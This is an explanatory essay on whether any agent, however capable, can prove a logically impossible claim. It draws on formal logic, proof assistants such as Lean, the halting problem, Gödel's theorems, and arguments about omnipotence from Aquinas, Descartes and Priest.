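# Whether any agent, however capable, can prove a logically impossible claim

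## What it means to prove an impossible claim

A mathematical proof reasons from stated assumptions to the claim it establishes. No such reasoning exists for some claims, such as 2 + 2 = 5, because logic excludes them. Does that limit apply to every reasoner, or only to those of ordinary ability? Philosophers have long asked this about beings of unlimited power. The question is now also practical, because AI systems write mathematical proofs that people have to decide whether to believe.

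No agent, however capable, can prove an impossible claim from sound axioms. But an agent can have something that passes for a proof, such as an argument with an unnoticed flaw or a computer file that a faulty program accepts. How far this answer holds depends on what "proof", "impossible" and "sound" mean, and people use all three words loosely in everyday speech.

### Axioms, rules and proofs

A formal proof in a system is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule of inference. An axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof. A rule of inference permits a step from earlier statements to a new one, as modus ponens does from P and "if P then Q" to Q. The last statement of a formal proof is a theorem of the system.

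The rules of a formal system must be explicit enough to apply without judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that in such a system a mechanical procedure can determine whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. The same procedure can therefore determine whether any finite list of statements is a proof. Even a proof that took years of inspired work to find can be checked this way, and the result does not depend on who wrote it.

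A contradiction is a statement joined to its own negation, "A and not A". Axioms are consistent if nobody can derive a contradiction from them, and sound if they prove only truths. On the ordinary view of truth, sound axioms are always consistent, because A and not A cannot both be true. But consistent axioms are not always sound. For example, suppose a system's only axiom is "7 is an even number" and it contains no other information about numbers. The system is consistent because no contradiction follows from that axiom, but it is unsound because it proves the axiom, which is false.

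From here on, an impossible claim is a contradiction or a claim whose negation is a theorem. Sound axioms never yield one, because the standard rules of logic preserve truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) gives the theorem that no deduction leads from true premises to a false conclusion. If the axioms are true, every line of a proof from them is also true, so an impossible claim, which is false, can't appear in the proof. This argument applies to any agent, since greater intelligence, memory or speed increases the number of proofs an agent can find but doesn't change which proofs exist.

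The argument depends on the axioms, because provability is always relative to a system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any statement without a proof in one system trivially has a proof in another that includes the statement as an axiom. An agent may add "2 + 2 = 5" to the axioms of arithmetic and prove it in one line. That proof is formally valid, but the axioms are no longer sound or even consistent. The last three words of the short answer exclude such systems.

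### Four things that people call impossible

The simplest case is an outright contradiction, such as "6 is even and 6 is not even". Its form alone makes it false, so a reader can reject it without knowing what "even" means.

The contradiction in 2 + 2 = 5 is not explicit, but it can be derived with a little arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic, the weakest of the standard systems, has seven axioms and writes each number as a zero followed by strokes, where each stroke marks the successor, or next number. Two is 0′′ and five is 0′′′′′. The axioms for addition turn 0′′ + 0′′ into 0′′′′. By another axiom, numbers with the same successor are equal, so if 0′′′′ equalled 0′′′′′, we could remove four strokes from each side and get 0 = 0′. This contradicts the axiom that zero is not the successor of any number, so "2 + 2 is not 5" is a theorem. A claim like 2 + 2 = 5, whose negation can be proved, is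 called refutable. In Lean, a widely used program for writing and checking proofs, this refutation takes one line, which appears as an example in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*. The line calls a procedure named "decide", which computes whether a statement is true and, if it is, produces the proof. When applied to the false statement 1 ≠ 1, the procedure stops with an error message that the proposition is false.

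People also call it impossible to trisect every angle with ruler and compass, or to write a program that decides, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever end. Here the claim is that such a method exists, and again its negation is a theorem. Pierre Wantzel proved the result about angles in 1837. Starting from a given unit, ruler and compass produce only lengths that can be written with whole numbers, the four operations of arithmetic and square roots. Trisecting an angle of 60 degrees would produce the cosine of 20 degrees, which is a solution of 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0, and no such expression solves that equation. The result about programs goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Both theorems exclude any method that covers every case with exactly the stated means, so even a cleverer person could not find one. They do not exclude success in particular cases, or with different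 means, which would be a different claim. A right angle is simple to trisect, a programmer can often show that one particular program ends, and a ruler with two marks on it will trisect any angle.

Other claims look hopeless only because nobody yet sees how to prove them. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes an online collaboration that studied 4,694 short algebraic laws, such as the commutative law that x combined with y equals y combined with x. For each ordered pair of laws, the participants asked whether every structure that obeys the first must also obey the second. They answered all of the roughly 22 million questions with the help of Lean. The hardest answer, that law 1729 does not imply law 817, took several months and just over 4,000 lines of code, so it could have seemed out of reach halfway through even though a proof existed.

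Participants in the same project also refuted the claim that law 677 implies law 255, so that claim is impossible and no agent can prove it. Whether the implication holds for finite structures is a separate question. Bolan and colleagues reported in December 2025 that extensive efforts had produced neither a proof nor a disproof of the finite claim. They guessed that it was false, but somebody may yet prove it.

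Undecidable statements are also not impossible in the sense used here. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. A stronger system with sound axioms may prove or disprove them.

### A "proof" that 1 = 2

A spurious proof is an argument or computer file that passes for a proof of a claim but is not one. A classic classroom example follows.

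1. Let a and b be equal numbers other than zero: a = b.
2. Multiply both sides by a: a² = ab.
3. Subtract b² from both sides: a² − b² = ab − b².
4. Factor both sides: (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b).
5. Cancel the common factor a − b: a + b = b.
6. Replace a by b, which line 1 allows: 2b = b.
7. Divide by b, which is not zero: 2 = 1.

Substituting numbers for the letters locates the error. With a = b = 1, line 4 reads 0 × 2 = 1 × 0, which is true, and line 5 reads 2 = 1, which is false, so the error lies in the step between them. That step cancels the factor a − b from both sides. Cancelling c from xc = yc to get x = y is valid only if c is not zero, and line 1 makes a − b equal to zero. Every other step is valid. Lines 6 and 7 correctly derive further false statements from line 5, and the division by b in line 7 is allowed because b is assumed not to be zero.

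The trick works on a reader because the proof never mentions that a − b must not be zero. Ordinary mathematical writing leaves out conditions that seem obvious, and a − b does not look like zero. A formal proof cannot omit this condition, because the cancellation rule requires it as an input. The author would have to derive it first, but line 1 yields only its negation, so a checker would stop at line 5.

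A proof is spurious if any of its steps is invalid, even if its conclusion is true. For example, striking out the two sixes in 16/64 gives the right value, 1/4, but the same method fails for nearly every other fraction.

### Why one contradiction ruins a system

Suppose someone overlooked the fault and accepted 1 = 2 as a theorem of arithmetic. Arithmetic also proves that 1 ≠ 2, so the system would contain a contradiction. Anyone could then derive any statement in four steps, including the claim that there is a largest prime number, which Euclid refuted.

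- Premise: 1 = 2 and 1 ≠ 2.
- Step 1: 1 = 2. This is one half of the premise.
- Step 2: 1 = 2, or there is a largest prime. An "or" statement follows from either of its parts.
- Step 3: 1 ≠ 2. This is the other half of the premise.
- Step 4: There is a largest prime. Step 2 offered two options and step 3 has removed one of them.

The reasoning did not depend on prime numbers. It would work for any other sentence, including "there is no largest prime", so the system proves every statement and its negation. Because a proof in such a system is no evidence that its conclusion is true, a single accepted contradiction makes the whole system fail, not just the part where it occurs.

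Logicians call this principle explosion. The argument is usually named after the twentieth-century logician C. I. Lewis, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits its discovery to William of Soissons in the twelfth century. In the late fifteenth century the Cologne School rejected the inference in step 4, and today logics called paraconsistent block explosion by giving up one rule or another. Their defenders point out that people do reason sensibly with inconsistent material. Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom had electrons orbiting without radiating energy, but it also included Maxwell's equations, which require them to radiate. Nobody used this contradiction to infer arbitrary claims about how electrons behave.

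Paraconsistent logicians reject explosion, the rule that anything follows from a contradiction. Their objection is a serious point about reasoning, but it gives no agent a way to prove impossible claims in ordinary mathematics, which uses different rules from theirs. Most paraconsistent logics do not assert that any contradiction is true, and only a small minority of philosophers, called dialetheists, believe that some are. Explosion holds in classical logic, in its best-known rival, intuitionistic logic, and in the systems behind the main proof-checking programs.

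### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software in which people write proofs that a machine can check. Leading examples are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Writing every step of a serious proof as a bare application of a rule would be too tedious, so these programs provide a more convenient language on top of a very minimal one.

A parser first works out the grammatical structure of what the user types, and the result then goes to an elaborator. *Bidirectional Elaborators à la Carte* (2026) describes elaboration as a process that transforms the user's code into a more explicit core language or fails with an error. For the statement 2 + 2 ≠ 5, the elaborator must determine that the numerals stand for natural numbers rather than, say, real numbers, and that the plus sign means addition of natural numbers. It must also unfold the sign ≠, which in Lean abbreviates "if 2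 + 2 = 5, then False", where False is a fixed statement with no proof.

The user can write out the proof in full, but more often uses tactics, which are small programs, such as "decide", that search for one. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of software verification, says that tactics in Rocq ultimately produce a term, an expression in the core language that records the whole proof. Lean works the same way.

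That term goes to the kernel, the small part of the program that decides whether to accept the proof. Every expression in Lean has a type. The type of a piece of data might be "natural number", and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. The kernel works out the type of the submitted term and accepts the proof if that type matches the theorem the user stated. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing such kernels, concludes that tactics therefore don't need to be trusted. Even if a tactic is badly written or an AI system guessed the proof, the kernel will reject a wrong term.

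A program meets the de Bruijn criterion if it produces a proof term that a small kernel can check. This is useful because people can inspect a small program closely and reimplement it. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) puts the kernel of one system, HOL Light, at only several hundred lines of code. The same survey lists Isabelle among the systems that have a kernel but leave no proof term. The safeguard in these systems is that only the kernel can create a theorem, one inference at a time.

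The kernel protects against a bad translation of the proof but not of the statement. If the elaborator mangles the proof, the kernel will almost certainly reject it, and if the mangled version still happens to prove the statement, no harm is done. If the elaborator or the user mangles the statement, the kernel will check a proof of the wrong statement and accept it. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, a record of discussions among Lean users, one contributor concludes that only the definitions and the theorem's statement have to be translated correctly.

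### When an accepted proof makes a claim true

The Lean Language Reference describes a series of increasingly strict checks. In the strictest, a tool called comparator builds the submitted proof in a sealed-off environment and rechecks it with the kernel, an independent checker or both. It also compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement that the user wrote beforehand. Even this check depends on several assumptions. Lean's logic must be sound, the comparison tool and the sealed environment must work as intended, and the checkers must not all share a fault. The person who wrote the trusted copy must also have written what they meant. For any proof assistant, these assumptions come down to three conditions: the logic is sound, the checking works correctly, and the formal statement means what its writer intended.

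**The axioms are sound.** A kernel works out what follows from the axioms but cannot check whether they are true. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, normally at most three, which the manual describes as standard and benign. Any others deserve attention. A user may have declared an extra axiom, or left a gap in the proof with the placeholder "sorry", which Lean turns into an axiom in place of the missing argument. Even carefully chosen axioms have turned out to be inconsistent.

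**The checker must be sound**, meaning that it accepts only real proofs. The checker's kernel is a program and can have bugs. A soundness bug lets it accept a proof of False, from which every other claim follows by explosion. Bolan and colleagues call such bugs rare but not entirely non-existent. The condition also covers the compiler, operating system and hardware that the kernel depends on. A second checker, written by a different author in a different programming language, reduces the risk because both programs would have to be wrong about the same file for a false proof to pass.

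The formal statement must mean the same thing as the claim. The kernel checks only the formal version, so it cannot detect a mismatch with the claim in English. Bolan and colleagues hold that human review is the only check against such mistakes. Because AI systems now translate claims into formal statements, researchers study these mistakes in their own right.

If all three conditions hold, the claim is true, because the checker's acceptance means that a formal proof exists, the soundness of the axioms makes its last line true, and that last line is the claim. So when a proof assistant accepts a proof of an impossible claim, at least one of the conditions has failed. To find out which, a careful user faced with an accepted proof that 1 = 2 would print the axioms, run the file through an independent checker, and then look at what the symbols stand for. In a number system with only one element,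 1 does equal 2, so the proof may be a valid proof of a trivial fact about that system.

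## Philosophical arguments about whether logic binds an all-powerful agent

The argument that nobody can prove an impossible claim assumes that the laws of logic hold. Theologians who believed in an all-powerful God asked whether those laws could limit him. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas answered that a contradiction does not describe anything that could be done, even by God. In the seventeenth, René Descartes answered that God made the truths of logic and could have made different ones. Some modern logicians go further and argue that certain contradictions are true. Most of the older arguments concern what an agent could bring about, not what it could prove.

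### Aquinas on what omnipotence covers

In *The Summa Theologica* (English edition of 1947), Aquinas accepted that God can do everything, but argued that this means everything possible, because power is always power to do something possible. He distinguished two senses of "possible". Something may be possible for a particular agent, or it may be absolutely possible, which depends only on whether the terms of its description are compatible. "Socrates is sitting" is absolutely possible, but "a man is a donkey" is not. Aquinas defined omnipotence as the power to do everything absolutely possible, because he thought possibility for a particular agent couldn't define it. If "possible" means possible for created things, the definition sets God's power too low. If it means possible for God, the definition says only that God can do what God can do.

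Aquinas used his theory of power to argue that omnipotence does not extend to contradictions. He held that every active power applies to a particular kind of object, as the power to heat applies to whatever can become hot. God's power rests on unlimited being, so it applies to whatever can exist in any way at all. Only something that would both be and not be falls outside that range. Aquinas therefore thought it better to say "that such things cannot be done, than that God cannot do them".

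Aquinas considered the objection that omnipotence would make everything possible and so abolish necessity. He replied that absolute possibility is not relative to any cause, higher or lower. This reply matters most for the question of proof, because it implies that more power expands what an agent can do without making the absolutely impossible possible. He applied it to the past. Before Socrates sat down, God could have prevented it. Afterwards, "Socrates did not sit" contradicts what happened, and no power can make it true. Raising the dead is different, since it exceeds the powers of nature but involves no contradiction.

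The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* gives a modern version of the argument. Suppose an agent could bring about an impossible state of affairs, such as a cube without a shape. Then it would be possible for the agent to do so, and therefore possible for an impossible state of affairs to obtain, which is a contradiction. The argument relies on the principle that an agent has the power to bring something about only if it is possible that the agent does so. Most philosophers find this obvious, but Earl Conee rejected it in 1991 to defend a power to bring about any state of affairs. His view implies that an agent can have a power it could never exercise under any circumstances.

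Another worry is that Aquinas went too far in treating a contradiction as something that "no intellect can possibly conceive". That is plausible for a man who is a donkey, but less so for the trisection of every angle with ruler and compass, which geometers attempted for some two thousand years. They understood the problem and knew what a solution would have to do, but it took Wantzel's algebra to find the contradiction. So it seems better to say that an impossible task can be perfectly intelligible even though nothing could count as completing it. This is enough to support Aquinas's conclusion, because an agent's failure at such a task is not due to a lack of strength or skill.

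### Descartes on the creation of logical truths

In April 1630, Descartes wrote to Marin Mersenne, a friar and mathematician, that mathematical truths depend on God as entirely as the rest of creation does (*Selected Correspondence of Descartes*, 2013). He said that God laid them down as a king lays down laws, and that calling them independent of God treated him like Jupiter, who was subject to the Fates. Descartes imagined Mersenne objecting that a king can change his laws. He replied, "He can change them, if his will can change", but held that God's will does not change. A month later he added that God had been as free to make the radii of a circle unequal as not to create the world.

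Fourteen years later, Descartes extended the claim to contradictions. The Jesuit Denis Mesland had asked how God could have been free to make contradictory statements true together. Descartes replied that God's power has no limits, so nothing could have forced God to make contradictory statements incompatible, and God could have done the opposite. He said that humans cannot conceive of this because God gave them finite minds, suited to the possibilities God chose. In 1648 he told the theologian Antoine Arnauld that he would not say that God cannot make an uphill without a downhill, or make one and two add up to something other than three. He would say only that his own mind could not conceive of such things.

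Commentators disagree about how strong Descartes's claim is. Harry Frankfurt, in *Descartes on the Creation of the Eternal Truths* (1977, reprinted 2009), took Descartes to mean that the truths of logic are not absolutely necessary. They seem necessary because human minds cannot think any other way, and God could have made both our minds and the truths different. Edwin Curley, in a 1984 article with the same title, defended a weaker reading, on which Descartes accepted that 2 + 2 = 4 is necessary but denied that it had to be necessary. In modal logic, where □p means "necessarily p", Curley's Descartes accepts □p and rejects □□p. A false sum is then really impossible, though it might have been possible if God had willed differently.

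Descartes's letters give some support to both readings. The remark about circles fits Frankfurt's. Curley can point to the letter to Mesland, where Descartes distinguished willing that something be necessary from willing it necessarily. Descartes was also not entirely consistent. In 1649 he told the English philosopher Henry More that undoing the past is altogether impossible and that God shows no lack of power by not doing it, which was also Aquinas's view.

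Curley's reading gives up a principle of the standard modal systems S4 and S5, that whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary. Frankfurt's reading has a more serious problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the doctrine that God can do anything "of questionable coherence", and one reason for doubt appears in the letter to Mesland, where Descartes argued from God's unlimited power that God could have made contradictories true together. This inference relies on the logic whose authority he was making conditional. If contradictories could be true together, "God could have done this" would not rule out "God could not have done this", and the conclusion would lose most of its content.

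### The paradox of the stone

Can God create a stone too heavy for God to lift? If so, God cannot lift the stone. If not, God cannot create it. Either way, there is something God cannot do, so it seems that God is not omnipotent.

In 1963, George Mavrodes answered the puzzle of whether God can create a stone too heavy for God to lift, along Aquinas's lines. If God is omnipotent, he argued, such a stone would be too heavy for a being that can lift anything. That description contradicts itself, so failing to create the stone is no limitation. If God is not omnipotent, the puzzle shows only that a being with limited power has limited power.

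C. Wade Savage objected in 1967 that the stone puzzle does not have to assume anything about God. It can be posed about an arbitrary being, and it then threatens to show that the idea of omnipotence is incoherent. He located the mistake in the step from "this being cannot create a stone that it cannot lift" to "this being's power is limited". Suppose a being can create a stone of any weight and can lift a stone of any weight. It can then lift every stone it creates, so it cannot create one that it cannot lift, but only because both abilities are unlimited.

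An omnipotent being cannot do everything that has a consistent description. A bricklayer can pour a block of concrete too heavy for its maker to lift, so "making something too heavy for its maker to lift" consistently describes a task, but an omnipotent being cannot perform it. A narrower definition, on which God can do something if the statement that God does it is consistent, avoids this problem. *Why Can't God Do Everything*, a reply to the philosopher Peter Geach, reports that Geach attributed this narrower position to Aquinas and attacked it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines omnipotence without listing tasks, as a degree of overall power that no being could exceed. On this definition, the bricklayer has an ability that the omnipotent being lacks, but still has less power overall.

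Frankfurt gave a shorter argument in *The Logic of Omnipotence* (1964, reprinted 2009), a comment on Mavrodes. Mavrodes had shown that creating a stone too heavy for God to lift is an impossible task. If God can perform impossible tasks, as Descartes held, then God can create the stone and then lift it. Lifting it is also impossible, but an objector who has allowed God one impossible feat has no obvious ground for refusing another.

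This is a good reply to the objector, though it proves less than it may seem to. Being able to do one thing does not generally mean being able to do another, and this is also true of impossible tasks. If God can do everything, possible or not, then God can lift the stone, but that follows from the assumption and not from the first feat. Nor does it help to argue that the first feat makes a contradiction true and that anything follows from a contradiction, because that argument uses the logic that God is supposed to have broken, and it would equally show that God fails to lift the stone. The reply still works as an argument from parity, since whatever rules out the second feat also ruled out the first.

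Frankfurt's step from one impossibility to the next holds for proofs in a classical formal system, because a proof of one impossible claim would yield a proof of every other by the principle of explosion.

### The case for true contradictions

Dialetheists hold that some contradictions are true. If they are right, someone may be able to prove a contradiction from true premises without any special power. Graham Priest has defended dialetheism since the late 1970s, most fully in *In Contradiction* (1987). His main example is the liar sentence, L: "L is not true".

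1. L is true if and only if L is not true. This applies to L the general principle that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it states.
2. Either L is true or L is not true.
3. If L is true, then by line 1 it is also not true.
4. If L is not true, then by line 1 it is also true.
5. In both cases, L is true and L is not true.

Priest regards this as a proof. Each line follows from principles about truth that people ordinarily accept, and he thinks rejecting any of them is worse than accepting the conclusion. For example, denying line 2 and holding that L is neither true nor false does not avoid the contradiction, because a sentence that is neither true nor false is not true, which is exactly what L states.

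In classical logic, accepting line 5 would mean accepting every statement. Priest's own system, the Logic of Paradox, prevents this by allowing a sentence to be true only, false only, or both. Negation exchanges truth and falsity, so if L is both, "not L" is also both. An "or" statement is true if at least one of its parts is true. An argument is valid if its conclusion is at least true whenever all its premises are at least true.

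The derivation of a largest prime from a contradiction can be repeated with the liar sentence L in place of 1 = 2. "L, or there is a largest prime" is at least true because L is, and "not L" is also at least true. The classical derivation then strikes out L and concludes that there is a largest prime. But that claim is false only, so the step leads from premises that are at least true to a conclusion that is not. The step fails because L can still make the "or" statement true even when "not L" is true. It looked safe because people normally assume that the truth of "not L" rules this out.

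Dropping this one rule is not enough, because of a puzzle that the logician Haskell Curry published in 1942. Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then there is a largest prime". Suppose C is true. Then if C is true, there is a largest prime. Since we have supposed C is true, there is a largest prime. This shows that if C is true, there is a largest prime. But that is what C states, so C is true, and there is a largest prime. The argument never uses "not", so dialetheists have to weaken the rules for "if" as well, and they disagree about how.

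Classical logicians usually reject line 1 of the liar argument. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a consistent classical theory containing basic arithmetic cannot define a truth predicate that satisfies the principle in line 1 for all its own sentences. One can define truth for the sentences of arithmetic in a richer language, but then a sentence of arithmetic cannot state its own untruth, so the liar argument cannot begin. Priest answers that English contains its own word "true", and that Tarski's method avoids the problem by replacing English with something more limited.

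The dispute leaves ordinary arithmetic mostly untouched. Priest's contradiction depends on the unrestricted principle about truth, which standard mathematics does not contain. In 1994 he considered whether arithmetic might also be inconsistent. He described number systems that make every theorem of ordinary arithmetic true but also contain some number n for which n = n + 1 is both true and false. The number n can be arbitrarily large, and the numbers below it can behave normally, so if n is large enough, 2 + 2 = 5 is false and not also true. If dialetheism is right, the claim that sound axioms never yield a contradiction needs an exception for the liar paradox and its relatives, but that exception does not allow anyone to prove false sums.

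### Whether anyone can revise logic

Priest's proposal assumes that logic is open to correction. W. V. Quine gave the best-known argument for this in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). He pictured knowledge as a web that meets experience only at its edges. When a prediction fails, people can revise many different parts of the web, in principle even its logic. He wrote that no statement is immune to revision, and mentioned a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by dropping the law that every statement is either true or false.

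Quine was less permissive in *Philosophy of Logic* (1970). He imagined a logician who accepts some sentence together with its negation but refuses to infer every other sentence from them. Quine thought that this logician no longer means negation by "not", and so "only changes the subject" when trying to deny the classical law. This view is compatible with his more permissive one, at least on the surface. People may adopt a different logical vocabulary, but doing so does not show that the old laws, as classical logicians meant them, were false.

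Priest replies that the classical logician has no special claim to the ordinary word "not", and that both sides are offering theories of the same negation. It is hard to see what would settle this, because the two sides agree about most inferences and have no neutral test for whether their few disagreements over rules are also disagreements over meaning.

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam argued that quantum mechanics gave reason to abandon the classical distributive law, which leads from "A, and either B or C" to "either A and B, or A and C". But in "There Is at Least One A Priori Truth" (1978), he proposed that nobody could ever have rational grounds for giving up the principle that not every statement is both true and false. A theory that contained every statement would also contain the denial of each of its predictions, so no observation could ever count in its favour. Dialetheists can agree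 with this, because although they accept some contradictions, they weaken the rules of logic precisely to avoid having to accept all of them.

Putnam's quantum logic, Priest's Logic of Paradox and the intuitionists' logic all remove rules from classical logic, so any proof in one of them is also a classical proof. Someone who adopts one of these logics and keeps the same axioms therefore cannot prove anything new, and will usually lose some theorems. To prove 2 + 2 = 5, they would have to add a rule or an axiom that leads to it.

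### Making a claim true and proving it

An agent can make "this door is red" true by painting the door, but painting it does not prove that it is red, and a proof that it is red would not change its colour. For claims like this, power over the facts is separate from the ability to give proofs. Descartes attributed power over the facts about numbers to God, which raises the question of what would follow about proofs if he were right.

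If God had made 2 + 2 equal 5, that claim would have been true, and perhaps somebody could have proved it, but it would not have been impossible. In fact 2 + 2 is 4, and Descartes held that God's will does not change. He also reserved the freedom to set such truths for God, so every created mind, however able, would still have to reason with the truths God had fixed and could not even conceive of the alternatives. Conee's position has a similar result. If an agent has the power to do the impossible but there is no possible situation in which it uses that power, there is also no possible situation in which anyone receives a proof of an impossible claim.

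Aquinas's argument applies to proofs with little change. A valid deduction cannot lead from truths to a falsehood, so "a valid deduction of a false sum from true axioms" is a contradictory description, and an agent that cannot produce one lacks no ability. Savage's point about the stone also applies. An unlimited reasoner could not devise a spurious proof so subtle that it could not find the flaw itself, for the same reason that an unlimited maker and lifter of stones cannot make one that it cannot lift. The reasoner could still write a spurious proof whose flaw no other reader could find.

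Of the positions here, only dialetheism bears directly on proof, because dialetheists offer the liar argument as a proof that anyone can follow. Whether it succeeds depends on principles about truth and on the meaning of "not". Greater intelligence would not change whether the argument's five lines are valid.

These arguments can therefore show that an agent's power makes no difference to whether it can prove a logically impossible claim, once the axioms, the rules and the meaning of "proof" are fixed. They cannot show that a particular set of axioms is true or even consistent, or help find the flaw in a page of algebra. Nor can they convince someone who rejects logic altogether, because every argument uses some logic. Aristotle made this point in the *Metaphysics*, where he thought that nobody could prove the law of non-contradiction to a person who denied it without assuming the law. He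 suggested asking the person to say something that meant one thing and not its opposite, and thought that arguing with them was impossible if they refused.

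## What the theorems of logic rule out for every prover

The philosophical arguments do not settle exactly what the limit on provers assumes. Logicians can answer this because they treat a proof as a finite list of statements and prove theorems about all such lists. One theorem shows that nobody can prove a falsehood from true axioms. Others show that some truths cannot be proved either, and that nobody can prove the consistency of a strong, consistent set of axioms from those axioms alone.

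### The soundness theorem

If all the axioms of a formal system are true and its rules never lead from true statements to a false one, then every theorem of the system is true. This result is called the soundness theorem.

The argument is by induction on the length of a proof. Take any proof with lines A₁, …, Aₙ, and suppose every line before Aₖ is true. There are two cases.

- Aₖ is an axiom. Then it is true, because all the axioms are.
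- Aₖ follows from earlier lines by a rule. Those lines are true and the rule preserves truth, so Aₖ is true.

The first line of the proof has no earlier line to follow from, so it must be an axiom and is true. The second line is therefore true, and so is each line after it, up to the last line, Aₙ, which is the theorem.

We still need to check that each rule preserves truth. Modus ponens leads from P and "if P then Q" to Q. If P were true and Q false, "if P then Q" would be false, so whenever both premises are true, Q is true as well. Another common rule leads from a statement about an arbitrary number, such as x + 0 = x, to "for every x, x + 0 = x". The first statement counts as true in a proof only if it holds whichever number x stands for, so the two statements amount to the same thing and the rule preserves truth. Classical logic has a handful of rules, and the others need similar checks.

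This argument uses only two facts about the list: it is finite, and each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The argument doesn't depend on who wrote the list or whether they found the lines by insight, luck or exhaustive search. An agent with more memory can write longer lists, but the induction covers every finite length, even if there are more lines than atoms in the universe.

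The theorem also helps locate the error in a bad proof. If the last line is false, some line must be the first false one. Every line before it is true, so either that first false line is a false axiom or the step that led to it broke a rule. Substituting numbers into the "proof" that 1 = 2 exposed its faulty cancellation this way.

### The halting problem

"This program decides halting" is an impossible claim that contains no visible contradiction. Suppose somebody offers a program H that is supposed to determine correctly, for any program P and any input x, whether P ever stops when run on x. We can use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program P and does the following.

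1. It runs H to find out whether P stops when P's own text is the input.
2. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H answers that it stops, and it stops if H answers that it runs forever. Either answer is wrong, and H also fails if it never answers.

The construction works for every program H, so every candidate has a counterexample D. Suppose a company publishes a ten-thousand-page proof that its program decides halting. A reader can construct D from that program and know, without reading the proof, that its conclusion is false. By the soundness theorem, the proof contains a false axiom or an invalid step, however capable its author is. Finding the error could take months.

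### What the result assumes about the axioms

If an axiom is false, the soundness theorem does not guarantee that what an agent proves is true, and the agent may derive falsehoods without any error in reasoning. How much it can then prove depends on whether the axioms are consistent.

An agent can prove any claim from inconsistent axioms, by the principle of explosion. But a consistent system that proves the negation of a claim cannot also prove the claim, because the two together would be a contradiction. Robinson arithmetic proves that 2 + 2 ≠ 5, so no agent can prove 2 + 2 = 5 in a consistent system that includes it, even if the system also has false axioms. Such a system may still prove false claims that it cannot refute.

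Anyone who relies on a proof therefore needs some reason to believe that the axioms are sound, or at least consistent. One might hope to get that reason by proving the system's consistency from its own axioms.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Peano arithmetic is the standard system for reasoning about whole numbers. It consists of Robinson arithmetic and the principle of induction, which says that if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Gödel showed how to assign a code number to every statement and every proof, so that claims about proofs become claims about numbers. "Peano arithmetic is consistent" becomes "no number codes a Peano arithmetic proof of 0 = 1", which can be written in the system's own language.

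Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. The same is true of every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, including ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all their work. The argument starts from a sentence G, which Gödel constructed so that the system proves "G if and only if G has no proof in this system".

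1. Suppose the system proved G. Checking that proof is a finite calculation, which the system can reproduce, so it would also prove "G has a proof". By the equivalence it would then prove "not G", and would be inconsistent. So if the system is consistent, G has no proof.
2. The reasoning in step 1 is elementary enough to carry out inside the system. The system therefore proves "if this system is consistent, then G has no proof".
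3. Suppose the system also proved "this system is consistent". By modus ponens it would prove "G has no proof", and by the equivalence it would prove G.
4. By step 1, a system that proves G is inconsistent.

Step 2 requires most of the work. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* reduces this step to three conditions on the formula that expresses provability, and estimates that verifying the hardest one for Peano arithmetic takes about a dozen pages.

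A system's proof of its own consistency would never have reassured a doubter, so Gödel's theorem deprived mathematics of less than it may seem. As the textbook points out, an inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent, so such a proof would exist even if the doubt were justified. Among the systems Gödel's theorem covers, only the inconsistent ones contain such a proof, so finding one would confirm the doubt.

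The theorem places more serious limits on what weaker systems can prove. David Hilbert had hoped to prove the consistency of strong theories about infinite sets in a weak theory about finite strings of symbols, whose axioms hardly anyone would question. But ZFC can prove everything the weak theory can, so if ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, the weak theory cannot prove ZFC's consistency either.

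A system with other axioms can prove Peano arithmetic consistent. Gerhard Gentzen did this in 1936, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, using a form of induction along an ordering much longer than that of the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that this form of induction is valid, so a doubter can ask why anyone should accept it. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026), a paper about AI systems that search for proofs and for security flaws, observes that if we prove a theory consistent in a stronger one, the stronger one needs a consistency proof too, and so on without end. It also points out that all proofs in a theory share the single assumption that the theory is consistent, which logicians have studied for a century. This view seems right, because although nobody can prove the axioms of arithmetic consistent without assuming something, those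 axioms have had far more scrutiny than any one proof that uses them.

### A consistent theory that proves a falsehood

Suppose we add to Peano arithmetic the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", meaning that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the new axiom is false, and the extended theory proves this false statement in one line.

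The extended theory is nevertheless consistent. If it led to a contradiction, the new axiom, "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", could be refuted in Peano arithmetic. That refutation would prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

Checking numbers one by one cannot expose the false axiom. For each particular number, the theory can prove by a separate check that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1. It also proves that some number does code such a proof. These results are not formally contradictory, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of the checks. Concluding from all the checks that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 would take a step with infinitely many premises.

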